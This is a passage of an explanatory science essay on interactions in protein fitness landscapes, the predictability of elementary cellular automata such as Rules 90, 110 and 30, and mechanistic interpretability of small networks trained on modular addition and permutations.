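The third column uses the formula above. The constant is the original protein's value, 10. Mutating site 1 raises this to 14, so its term is 4. Likewise, the terms for sites 2 and 3 are 2 and 6. With sites 1 and 2 both mutated, the constant and the single terms predict 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. The measurement is 20, so the pair term is 4. The other two pair terms, calculated the same way, are 0 and −4. For the triple mutant, the constant, single terms and pair terms predict 10 + 4 + 2 + 6 + 4 + 0 − 4 = 22. The measurement is 30, so the three-way term is 8.

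In the last column, we code a mutated site as +1 and an original one as −1, and every term uses all eight measurements. The constant is their average, 17. The four variants with site 1 mutated average 21 and the other four average 13, so the term for site 1 is half the difference, 4. For the pair term of sites 1 and 2, we compare the variants in which those sites are in the same state (average 19) with those in which they differ (average 15), and half the difference is 2. For the three-way term, we compare the variants with an odd number of mutations (average 18) with those with an even number (average 16), and half the difference is 1.

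Both columns reproduce all eight measurements exactly, but they differ in how large the three-way term looks. In the third column, it is larger than any single or pair term. In the last column, each term explains a share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) proportional to its square. The single terms explain 83 per cent, the pair terms 14 per cent and the three-way term 3 per cent. Without the three-way term, the third column is still exactly right for seven variants but wrong by 8 for the triple mutant, while the last column is wrong by 1 for all eight. Whether the three-way interaction is "large" therefore depends on whether we care about the triple mutant or about all eight variants.

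### Nearly every variant at four sites

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so each site has 20 possible states. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, studied GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. GB1 is only 56 amino acids long, but that allows about 7 × 10⁷² sequences. They varied four sites, which have 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, and measured 149,361 of them, according to *Bayesian optimization with evolutionary and structure-based regularization for directed protein evolution*.

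The researchers attached each protein to the RNA molecule that encodes it, exposed the mixture to part of an antibody and kept the proteins that stuck. They sequenced the RNA before and after to see which variants had become more common. A variant's change in frequency depends on both how well it folds and how tightly it binds. Most variants did worse than the natural protein, but 2.4 per cent did better, and the best was nearly nine times as good.

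Wu and colleagues chose these four sites because they interact. An earlier study had tested pairs of mutations throughout GB1, and the four sites accounted for 12 of the 20 strongest positive interactions. The new data also contained interactions among three sites. Changing site 41 to leucine and site 54 to histidine gave a positive interaction if site 39 was isoleucine, but a negative one if site 39 was tyrosine or tryptophan. The three sites touch one another in the protein's core, so a bulky amino acid at one can leave too little room for the others.

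Such interactions affect how a protein can evolve. Four mutations can occur in 24 different orders. The researchers looked at 29 cases in which the variant with all four mutations was the best of the 16 possible combinations, and no intermediate was better than all its neighbours. In each case, between 1 and 12 of the 24 orders improved the protein at every step. Evolution can sometimes get around a blocked step by changing a site to a third amino acid and replacing it later. Testing only two amino acids at each site would miss these detours.

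### How the scale creates interactions

Some interactions come from how researchers measure a property. CR9114, an influenza antibody, differs from its ancestor at 16 sites. Researchers have measured how well all 65,536 combinations of the old and new amino acids bind to several strains of the virus. For one strain, H3, a variant binds detectably only if it has the favourable amino acid at each of three specific sites. This looks like a three-way interaction, since one or two of the changes seem to have no effect.

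Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, explain it with almost no interactions. They give each variant a score s, to which each amino acid adds a fixed amount. The measurement follows an S-shaped curve: it stays near a lower limit when s is very low, rises, and levels off near an upper limit. If the limits are 0 and 1, the curve is

y = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

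Suppose that the original protein has a score of −4 and each of three mutations adds 2. With zero, one, two and three mutations, the measurements are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The first mutation adds 0.10 to the measurement and the second adds 0.38, although each raises the score by 2. If we apply the formula from the last section to the measurements, each pair has a term of +0.28 and the triple has a term of −0.28. If we first convert the measurements back to scores, all of these terms are zero.

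Such a curve often has a physical cause. For example, a protein may switch between a working and a non-working shape, and mutations change the energy difference between the two. The mutations' effects on that energy may add up even though their effects on the fraction of molecules in the working shape do not. Instruments also have detection limits, so two variants that bind too weakly to detect get the same value even if one binds a hundred times more weakly than the other.

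Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. If a mutation improves one variant of the protein and harms another, it does so on any scale that preserves the variants' ranking. Wu and colleagues found many such reversals in GB1. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) recommends fitting a single curve first, then adding low-order interactions to account for what the curve doesn't explain.

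The yeast results also depend on the scale. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025) points out that Kuzmin and colleagues multiplied to get a mutant's expected growth but subtracted to measure how far the mutant was from that expectation. Mixing the two operations never changes whether an interaction is positive or negative for pairs of genes, but it can for triples.

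For example, suppose three single mutants each grow to 0.8 of normal size and each double mutant grows to 0.5. Without interactions, we would expect 0.64 for the doubles and 0.512 for the triple. On the multiplicative scale, each pair interaction reduces growth by a factor of 0.5/0.64, so the triple should reach 0.512 × (0.5/0.64)³ = 0.244. On the mixed scale, each pair interaction subtracts (0.64 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.112, so the triple should reach 0.512 − 0.336 = 0.176. If the triple reaches 0.2, its three-way interaction is negative on the first scale and positive on the second.

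Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 three-gene interactions that Kuzmin's group had reported in two studies, and 12 per cent changed sign. They also found nearly 500 negative interactions that the original formula had missed. The genes in these interactions were unusually likely to have overlapping functions, which is some evidence that the multiplicative scale is better.

### The dispute over high-order terms

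Biologists disagree about how much interactions among three or more sites in a protein matter. Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 datasets, including GB1 and CR9114, each covering between 32 and 160,000 possible variants. They measured each term relative to the average, as in the last column of the table, and fitted an S-shaped curve at the same time. They tested each model by fitting it to some variants and predicting the others. Single terms typically explained 91 per cent of the variance. Models that also included pair terms typically explained 96 per cent, and at least 92 per cent in every dataset. Three-way terms typically added only 2 percentage points.

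Much of this depended on the curve. Without it, single terms typically explained 59 per cent and single and pair terms together 87 per cent. The most extreme case was the binding of CR9114 to a strain of influenza B, where 99.9 per cent of variants were at the lower limit of detection. Adding the curve raised the share that single terms explained from 1 to 97 per cent. Researchers already had these measurements, so what they had been missing was a method. (Nearly all of the variance there comes from about 65 variants, however, so the 97 per cent is less impressive than it sounds.)

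In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) criticised an early version of this work, partly to defend their own analyses of some of the same data. Most earlier studies had also fitted their terms to all the variants together. Models of the same order fitted this way make identical predictions whether their terms are relative to the original protein or to the average, so Dupic and colleagues argued that the new method was no more accurate. They found that a model with terms up to the fifth order predicted best for one of the CR9114 datasets. They also objected to the curve because the measurement in many of the datasets was already an energy. Energies should add up without further conversion, so a curve might distort the biology.

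Replying in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024), Park and colleagues accepted that the predictions are identical, but argued that the terms mean different things and that only terms relative to the average show how much each order contributes across all variants. High-order terms relative to the original protein combine many separate measurements, so they accumulate noise and can look large when the true value is zero. An instrument that cannot detect weak binding still has a lower limit when its results are expressed as energies.

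Park and colleagues have the better argument about the curve. In simulated data that included three-way interactions, their method did not mistake these for effects of the curve. In a real dataset where almost every variant was within the instrument's range, adding the curve changed very little. Both results are to be expected if the curve mostly corrects for the limits of measurement.

But an interaction that explains little of the variance can still matter. In some datasets, up to 2 per cent of variants differed from the pair model's prediction by more than a fifth of the full range, because of high-order interactions or noise. An engineer looking for better versions of GB1 cares mostly about the best 2.4 per cent of variants, and a model that explains nearly all the variance can still be wrong about some of them.

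The datasets also varied at most 16 sites and kept the rest of the protein fixed. Park and colleagues suggest that these changes probably either preserved the protein's overall shape or unfolded it entirely, and that high-order interactions might appear in experiments that include several shapes. Evidence from larger changes is still limited. The 2025 article *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* describes an experiment on hundreds of thousands of variants of a small protein part called SH3. The study's first author, Albert Escobedo, said in the article that stability is "more like Lego than Jenga", because one change rarely brings down the whole structure.

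Later results are mixed. *Biophysical trade-offs in antibody evolution are resolved by conformation-mediated epistasis* reports that interactions explain 9 to 22 per cent of the variation in how tightly an antibody binds to three coronavirus strains. *Inference and visualization of complex genotype-phenotype maps with gpmap-tools* describes a clearer exception outside proteins. In a short stretch of RNA that helps bacteria start making a protein, three neighbouring positions act mostly through interactions among more than two positions.

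A short explanation can take a lot of data to find. In every dataset except GB1, 6 to 44 terms were enough to explain 90 per cent of the variance. For CR9114 and influenza B, ten single terms were enough, but finding them from randomly chosen variants took about 16,000 measurements, because nearly all variants were at the lower limit of the instrument's range and gave little information. Another antibody had the same number of possible variants, but almost all were within the instrument's range, and 99 measurements were enough.

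Measuring only the single and double mutants of the natural protein does not solve this. Park and colleagues found that terms calculated this way typically explained less than 20 per cent of the variance when used to predict variants with more mutations, even with the curve. They suggest instead measuring the single and double mutants of each of several distantly related proteins.

### Prediction without a short explanation

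Because the effects of single mutations explain so much, a program can predict the combined effects of many mutations well without having learned how they interact. preLights, a site where biologists discuss new papers, makes this point about MULTI-evolve, a machine-learning tool that predicts the effects of combining many mutations. Its developers said it could learn interactions in a wide range of proteins, but they did not compare it with a model that only adds up the single effects.

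AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from known proteins to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Biologists had worked on this problem for decades, and AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold did not provide a short set of rules that a chemist could use to work out a structure by hand. Whatever it learned about folding is spread over millions of weights, all of which researchers can read. It is also hard to know how far such learning extends beyond the examples. In *Identifying the limits of protein evolution* (2026), the biologist Fyodor Kondrashov asks how confident anyone can be that AI tools for designing proteins will produce truly diverse designs, when nobody knows how representative the known proteins are of all possible ones.

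## Cellular automata: complete rules without a shortcut

AlphaFold predicts structures without providing a short rule for them. By contrast, some cellular automata have a complete rule that fits on one line, but nobody knows a quick way to predict their behavior. Because the rule defines the automaton, there is nothing left to measure.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a table with eight entries specifies the rule completely. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began studying these automata in the early 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight entries as a binary number.

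| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Rule 90 and its shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The first few steps from a single 1 in a row of zeros are easy to work out by hand. Every row in the table below is centred on the same cell, and all cells not shown are 0.

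| Step | Cells | Row of Pascal's triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 10001 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 |

Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. Rule 90 does the same addition but keeps only whether the result is odd or even. Every second cell, starting from the left, is 1 where the number in the triangle is odd and 0 where it is even. The cells in between are always 0.

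This gives a shortcut, because mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to tell whether a number in the triangle is odd without calculating it. If we count rows and entries from zero, and write the row number t and the entry number k as sums of different powers of two, entry k is odd exactly when every power in k also appears in t. For example, 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Entry 520 of that row is odd, because 520 is 512 + 8, but entry 521 is even, because 521 is 512 + 8 + 1 and 1 is not in the sum for 1,000. These entries correspond to the cells 40 and 42 places to the right of the centre, so we can tell that the first is 1 and the second is 0 at step 1,000 without calculating the 999 steps in between.

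Other starting rows also have a shortcut. After one step, a cell's value is the sum of its two neighbours' starting values, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. After two steps, it is the sum of the starting values two places to the left and right, because the cell's own starting value is added twice and cancels. Repeating the argument gives jumps of 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, so we can reach step 1,000 in six jumps. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) shows the same cancellation for Rule 102, which adds each cell to its right-hand neighbour. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates if we apply the rule directly, but only one addition with the shortcut.

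Rule 90 is tractable even though its interaction order can be very high. At step 1,023, a cell's value depends jointly on 1,024 starting cells, and changing any one of them changes that value. As with the box whose lamp lights when an odd number of switches is on, the cell's value follows a short rule that anyone testing only small groups of cells would miss.

### Rule 110 as a computer

Rule 110 is just as short. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) says that a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. But the effects of separate cells do not add as they do under Rule 90. A single 1 becomes 11 after one step, growing to the left. If the effects added, two adjacent 1s would become 101. They become 111, so the cancellation that gave us the shortcut does not work here.

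When Rule 110 runs for a while, small patterns called gliders travel across a regular background and change when they collide. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that the rule was universal, meaning that it could carry out any computation. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof into two parts, both about a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system. This computer has a string of 0s and 1s and a list of words that it cycles through. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end. The first part of the proof shows that some cyclic tag system can simulate any computer. The second shows that Rule 110 can simulate that system, with gliders as the symbols and collisions as the operations.

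Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Rule 110 never stops, but *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) describes an equivalent question, whether a certain glider will ever appear. Because Rule 110 is universal, this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every starting row.

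A finite run is still predictable. A cell's value after t steps depends on 2t + 1 starting cells, and t² table lookups are enough to find it. Some starting rows are easy to predict even under a universal rule, such as a row of zeros, which never changes. Cook's starting rows have patterns that repeat forever in both directions, and Esolang's wiki page *Rule 110* notes that nobody has shown the rule to be universal from a finite pattern.

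Complex behavior can also come from combining rules that are simple on their own. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) describes a row in which the cells take turns following Rules 36, 37 and 5. Each of these rules produces only frozen or oscillating patterns when every cell follows it. But if we write each 0 of Rule 110 as 100 and each 1 as 000, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly. Someone could know everything about how each rule behaves alone and still not expect the mixture to be a universal computer.

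### How hard a finite run is

Cook's proof did not establish much about how quickly Rule 110 can simulate a computer. People originally assumed that it would need exponentially more steps than the computer itself, so runs of any practical length might still have been easy to predict. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that the number of extra steps grows only polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the length of the computation. They also proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

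The problem here is to find a cell's value after t steps, given the starting cells that can affect it. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be efficiently converted into it. A shortcut for a P-complete problem can therefore be a shortcut for every problem in P.

These shortcuts use many processors at once. With one processor per cell, applying Rule 110 directly for t steps takes t rounds, whereas the jumps for Rule 90 take at most as many rounds as t has binary digits. If we could predict Rule 110 with a polynomial number of processors, in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits in t, then every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel solution. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

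P-completeness does not rule out a single-processor method that needs far fewer than t² operations. It also concerns the hardest starting rows, so typical ones could be easier. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it infers from Rule 110's universality that predicting a cell requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". Direct simulation takes only polynomial time, so even the hardest finite runs of Rule 110 are, as far as anyone knows, much easier than an NP-hard problem such as finding the ground state of a three-dimensional spin glass.

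### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's broader idea is that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method predicts them drastically more efficiently than running them. *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) sorts automata into four classes. Those in the first settle into a uniform state, and those in the second into repeating or nested patterns. Those in the third look random, and those in the fourth, which include Rule 110, have moving structures like gliders. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

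This idea is difficult to turn into a theorem because "drastically more efficient" has no agreed meaning. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) proposes that, for almost all starting states, any method of predicting step t should take time at least proportional to t. But even Rule 90 meets this standard at step 1,023, because just reading the 1,024 starting cells takes that long. A useful definition would have to distinguish reading the input from following the steps.

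Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 is universal and P-complete, but not that it is irreducible in Wolfram's strong sense. They know even less about Rule 30, whose pattern looks random when it starts from a single 1. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for proofs about its centre column, the sequence of values that the starting cell takes. One question is whether the column ever starts to repeat, which it does not do in its first billion steps. Another, listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*, is whether finding the nth value takes work at least proportional to n, which is roughly the question of whether the column is irreducible.

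*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) proves that the column never becomes constant. It could still end up alternating between 0 and 1, or repeating in some longer cycle. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some small shortcuts. It shows that a machine with a fixed number of internal states, reading the binary digits of n from right to left, would need at least 8,191 states to give every value in the column. This leaves all other methods open, and the paper says that its results do not answer the prize questions.

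### Giving up some of the detail

Scientists rarely want to know the state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, therefore tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules, replacing blocks of cells with single cells as in renormalization. They tried every possible summary for small blocks and required the resulting rule to be exact, whereas physicists usually choose a summary that makes physical sense, such as the majority value, and accept approximations.

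They describe the search in more detail in a second paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They first chose a block size N and a summary, which assigns a value to each possible block. They then took every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, ran the original rule for N steps and summarised the middle block. If two sets with the same three values led to different values for the middle block, the summary had failed. Otherwise the values followed a coarse rule, one step of which was equivalent to N steps of the original.

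With two-cell blocks and two summary values, there are only 14 summaries to try, excluding the two that give every block the same value. With four-cell blocks there are 65,534, and as blocks grow there are soon too many to search. For larger blocks, Israeli and Goldenfeld started by giving just two kinds of block the same summary, then merged others wherever the test required it. The resulting rules often had more than two values per cell.

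They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents, formed by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. Rule 154 is in Wolfram's second, simpler class, so a rule for which they found no coarse-graining does not have to look complicated.

We can check one of the successes by hand. Under Rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting pattern looks random. We summarise each block of three cells as 1 if all three are 1, and as 0 otherwise. Checking the combinations shows that three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s a step earlier, which in turn need seven the step before, and nine the step before that. So after three steps a block is all 1s only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only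 if it and both its neighbours were 1, so solid stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends.

Rule 128 predicts those stretches perfectly but leaves out everything else in the pattern. Swapping one mixed block in the starting row for another doesn't change the coarse row, but it can change the detailed pattern over an ever-growing region. With a random starting row, the coarse row also soon contains only zeros, because long stretches of 1s are rare.

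Rule 184 has a more informative coarse-graining. The rule is a simple model of traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarised each pair of cells by the number of cars it held. The coarse rule still shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it jams, without tracking the exact position of each car.

Some of the 240 successes are nearly worthless, including the simplest one for Rule 110. The block 01010 can appear in Rule 110's starting row but never afterwards, so a summary that is 1 for this block and 0 for all others is always 0 after the starting row. This prediction about a universal automaton is correct, but we learn almost nothing from it about what the automaton does. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later extended the search for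 two-valued summaries to blocks of seven cells and found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another. By their list, 32 of them were empty in this way.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in another universal automaton, which has 14 possible values per cell. Its designers had left some entries in its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its value. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gave a coarse-graining with four values in which nothing ever changes. This coarse-graining identifies three kinds of persistent structure and correctly predicts that they will stay where they are, but it leaves out the rest of the computation.

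So a system can have no complete shortcut and still have a short, useful description of some of its behaviour. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further, arguing that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables, and gives the gas law as an example of what the right variables can do. This is a good reason to look for such variables, but no choice of variables will produce an algorithm that can always determine whether a given glider will appear in Rule 110.

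Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. They argue that the table for a large block is enormous, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so it must be highly structured. They could not prove that this structure guarantees a coarse-graining, though their experiments with random rules support the idea. Even if it does, many of these coarse-grainings could be as empty as the one for Rule 110.

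Song and Grochow's larger search found no coarse-graining for any of the 16 remaining rules. Trying every summary of a seven-cell block would have taken about 10²⁸ years at a millisecond each, so their program abandoned a partial summary as soon as it failed the test. But they could not prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so Rule 30 may still have one.

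## A small trained network explained in full

A trained network can be the reverse of Rule 30. It can have hundreds of thousands of weights in no visible order, yet what they compute can be described briefly. The best-known example is a small network that adds two whole numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out most of its method from the weights, and other researchers have been checking and correcting their account since.

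Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks do the same with 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't rule out any answer.

### From memorising to generalising

Networks trained on such tasks can improve suddenly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation and tested them on the rest. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the other examples until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".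 They also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, and saw that the numbers lay around a loop.

Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs for modulo 113, or about 3,830 pairs. The network has about 227,000 weights, calculated from the sizes of its parts. It first converts each input number into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. A step called attention mixes the lists for the two inputs, and 512 artificial neurons process the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. It soon learned its training examples, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them to add nearly all the other pairs correctly.

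### How the network adds

When Nanda and colleagues plotted the network's activations against the input numbers, they saw waves. They used a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. A wave of frequency k repeats k times as the input goes from 0 to 112. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a non-negligible amplitude in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used just five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

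For each of these frequencies, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of the tip of a clock hand at angle wa. It does the same for b. The attention step and the neurons then combine the two hands into one at the angle w(a+b), according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

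The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c. Multiplying and adding gives the score for c at this frequency:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c equals a+b, or differs from it by 113, and less than 1 otherwise. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because a difference of 113 turns the hand through a whole number of circles, back to the same place.

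Days of the week make a smaller example. If we number them from 0 to 6, counting days is addition modulo 7, and four days after day 5 is day 2. At frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or 51.4°. Day 5 becomes the pair (−0.22, −0.97), and the number 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine for day 2. The table shows the scores from this calculation at frequencies 1 and 2, and their sums.

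| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, and with two it scores 1.60 higher, because the waves all peak at the right answer but mostly cancel elsewhere. Adding frequencies matters much more for modulo 113, where a single frequency gives some wrong answers a score of 0.998, so close to the right answer's 1 that a slight error could change the result. If the network's five frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

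### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They first compared the formula's predictions with all 1.4 million scores the network produces (113 possible answers for each of 12,769 inputs). With only the five frequencies and one fitted strength for each, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

They then removed frequencies from the network's scores and measured the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss is near zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1, and 4.73 when it gives all 113 answers the same probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse. In another test, they removed only the ten patterns in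 the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, and the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

These ablations were much more informative than Jonas and Kording's ablations of single transistors, because Nanda and colleagues had an account that predicted which parts would matter. They also removed frequencies rather than individual neurons. Frequency 14 alone involves 44 neurons, and switching them off one at a time would not have revealed its role.

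The account also explains the sudden improvement during training. Nanda and colleagues calculated two progress measures for earlier versions of the network, the loss with only the key frequencies and the loss without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised its examples, and the key frequencies played no part. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them more and more, although its loss on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came after that, while the memorised solution was disappearing.

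*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found even stronger evidence of hidden progress in simpler networks without attention. Some were trained with so many wrong answers that they could not generalise and scored only 0.4 per cent, but an idealised network built from the positions of the waves in their weights scored 95.8 per cent.

Progress measures have so far been most useful in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues could calculate theirs only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not predict when the improvement would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. Progress measures also don't explain why training produces waves, which *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats as a separate and partly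 open question.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons computed the right products, but not how the neurons did so. The identities require multiplying a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, but a neuron only adds up weighted inputs and replaces negative totals with zero.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks may not need to multiply. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. They concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the method above, which they called the Clock, and that the others used a different method, the Pizza.

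The Pizza method also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The new first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and it is hard to tell which line it is on. In the days-of-the-week example, adding 5 and 1 at frequency 1 gives a factor of only 0.22, which shrinks all the scores and makes errors more likely. At frequency 2 the factor for the same pair is 0.90, so a second frequency can make up for the small factor at the first. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks got 32.8 per cent of sums right when they kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

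In this network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores that came from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. So there seemed to be two algorithms for the same task, as with the crab and lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the neurons do in Pizza networks. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the correct answer, so the neurons have to double the angle. Each neuron has a preferred direction and outputs zero if the midpoint is more than 90° away from it. Its output weights raise the scores of answers at twice its preferred angle. The preferred directions are spread around the circle, and adding up the neurons' contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The exact area would give the doubled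 angle precisely. In the network they studied most closely, the neurons' total differed from the exact area by 3 to 5 per cent.

They also found that the complete scores of this supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the scores where the Pizza method is weak.

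Other researchers doubt that the two methods are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks use versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller ones. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both networks, more than 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency lay in a flat disc, the pattern expected of a Pizza. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

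A network's answers can't settle this, because networks of both kinds can add perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose steps also match the network's. Everyone in this debate accepts the circles at the start and roughly the same cosine scores at the end. They disagree about the steps between, and the 2025 evidence on those steps counts against the original account.

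### Disputes over permutations

Researchers have disagreed even more about networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Doing one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, which the network learns to output. Each input is a pair of permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues claimed that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. This would naturally extend the method of turning clock hands. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and argued instead that its neurons sort permutations into classes, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

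*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both groups had described real properties of single neurons, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. In the paper's account, the network uses a small set of points that each permutation rearranges. In the main case these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. This account covers both earlier observations, because a matrix describes how each permutation moves the points, and the permutations that send a given point to the same place form a class.

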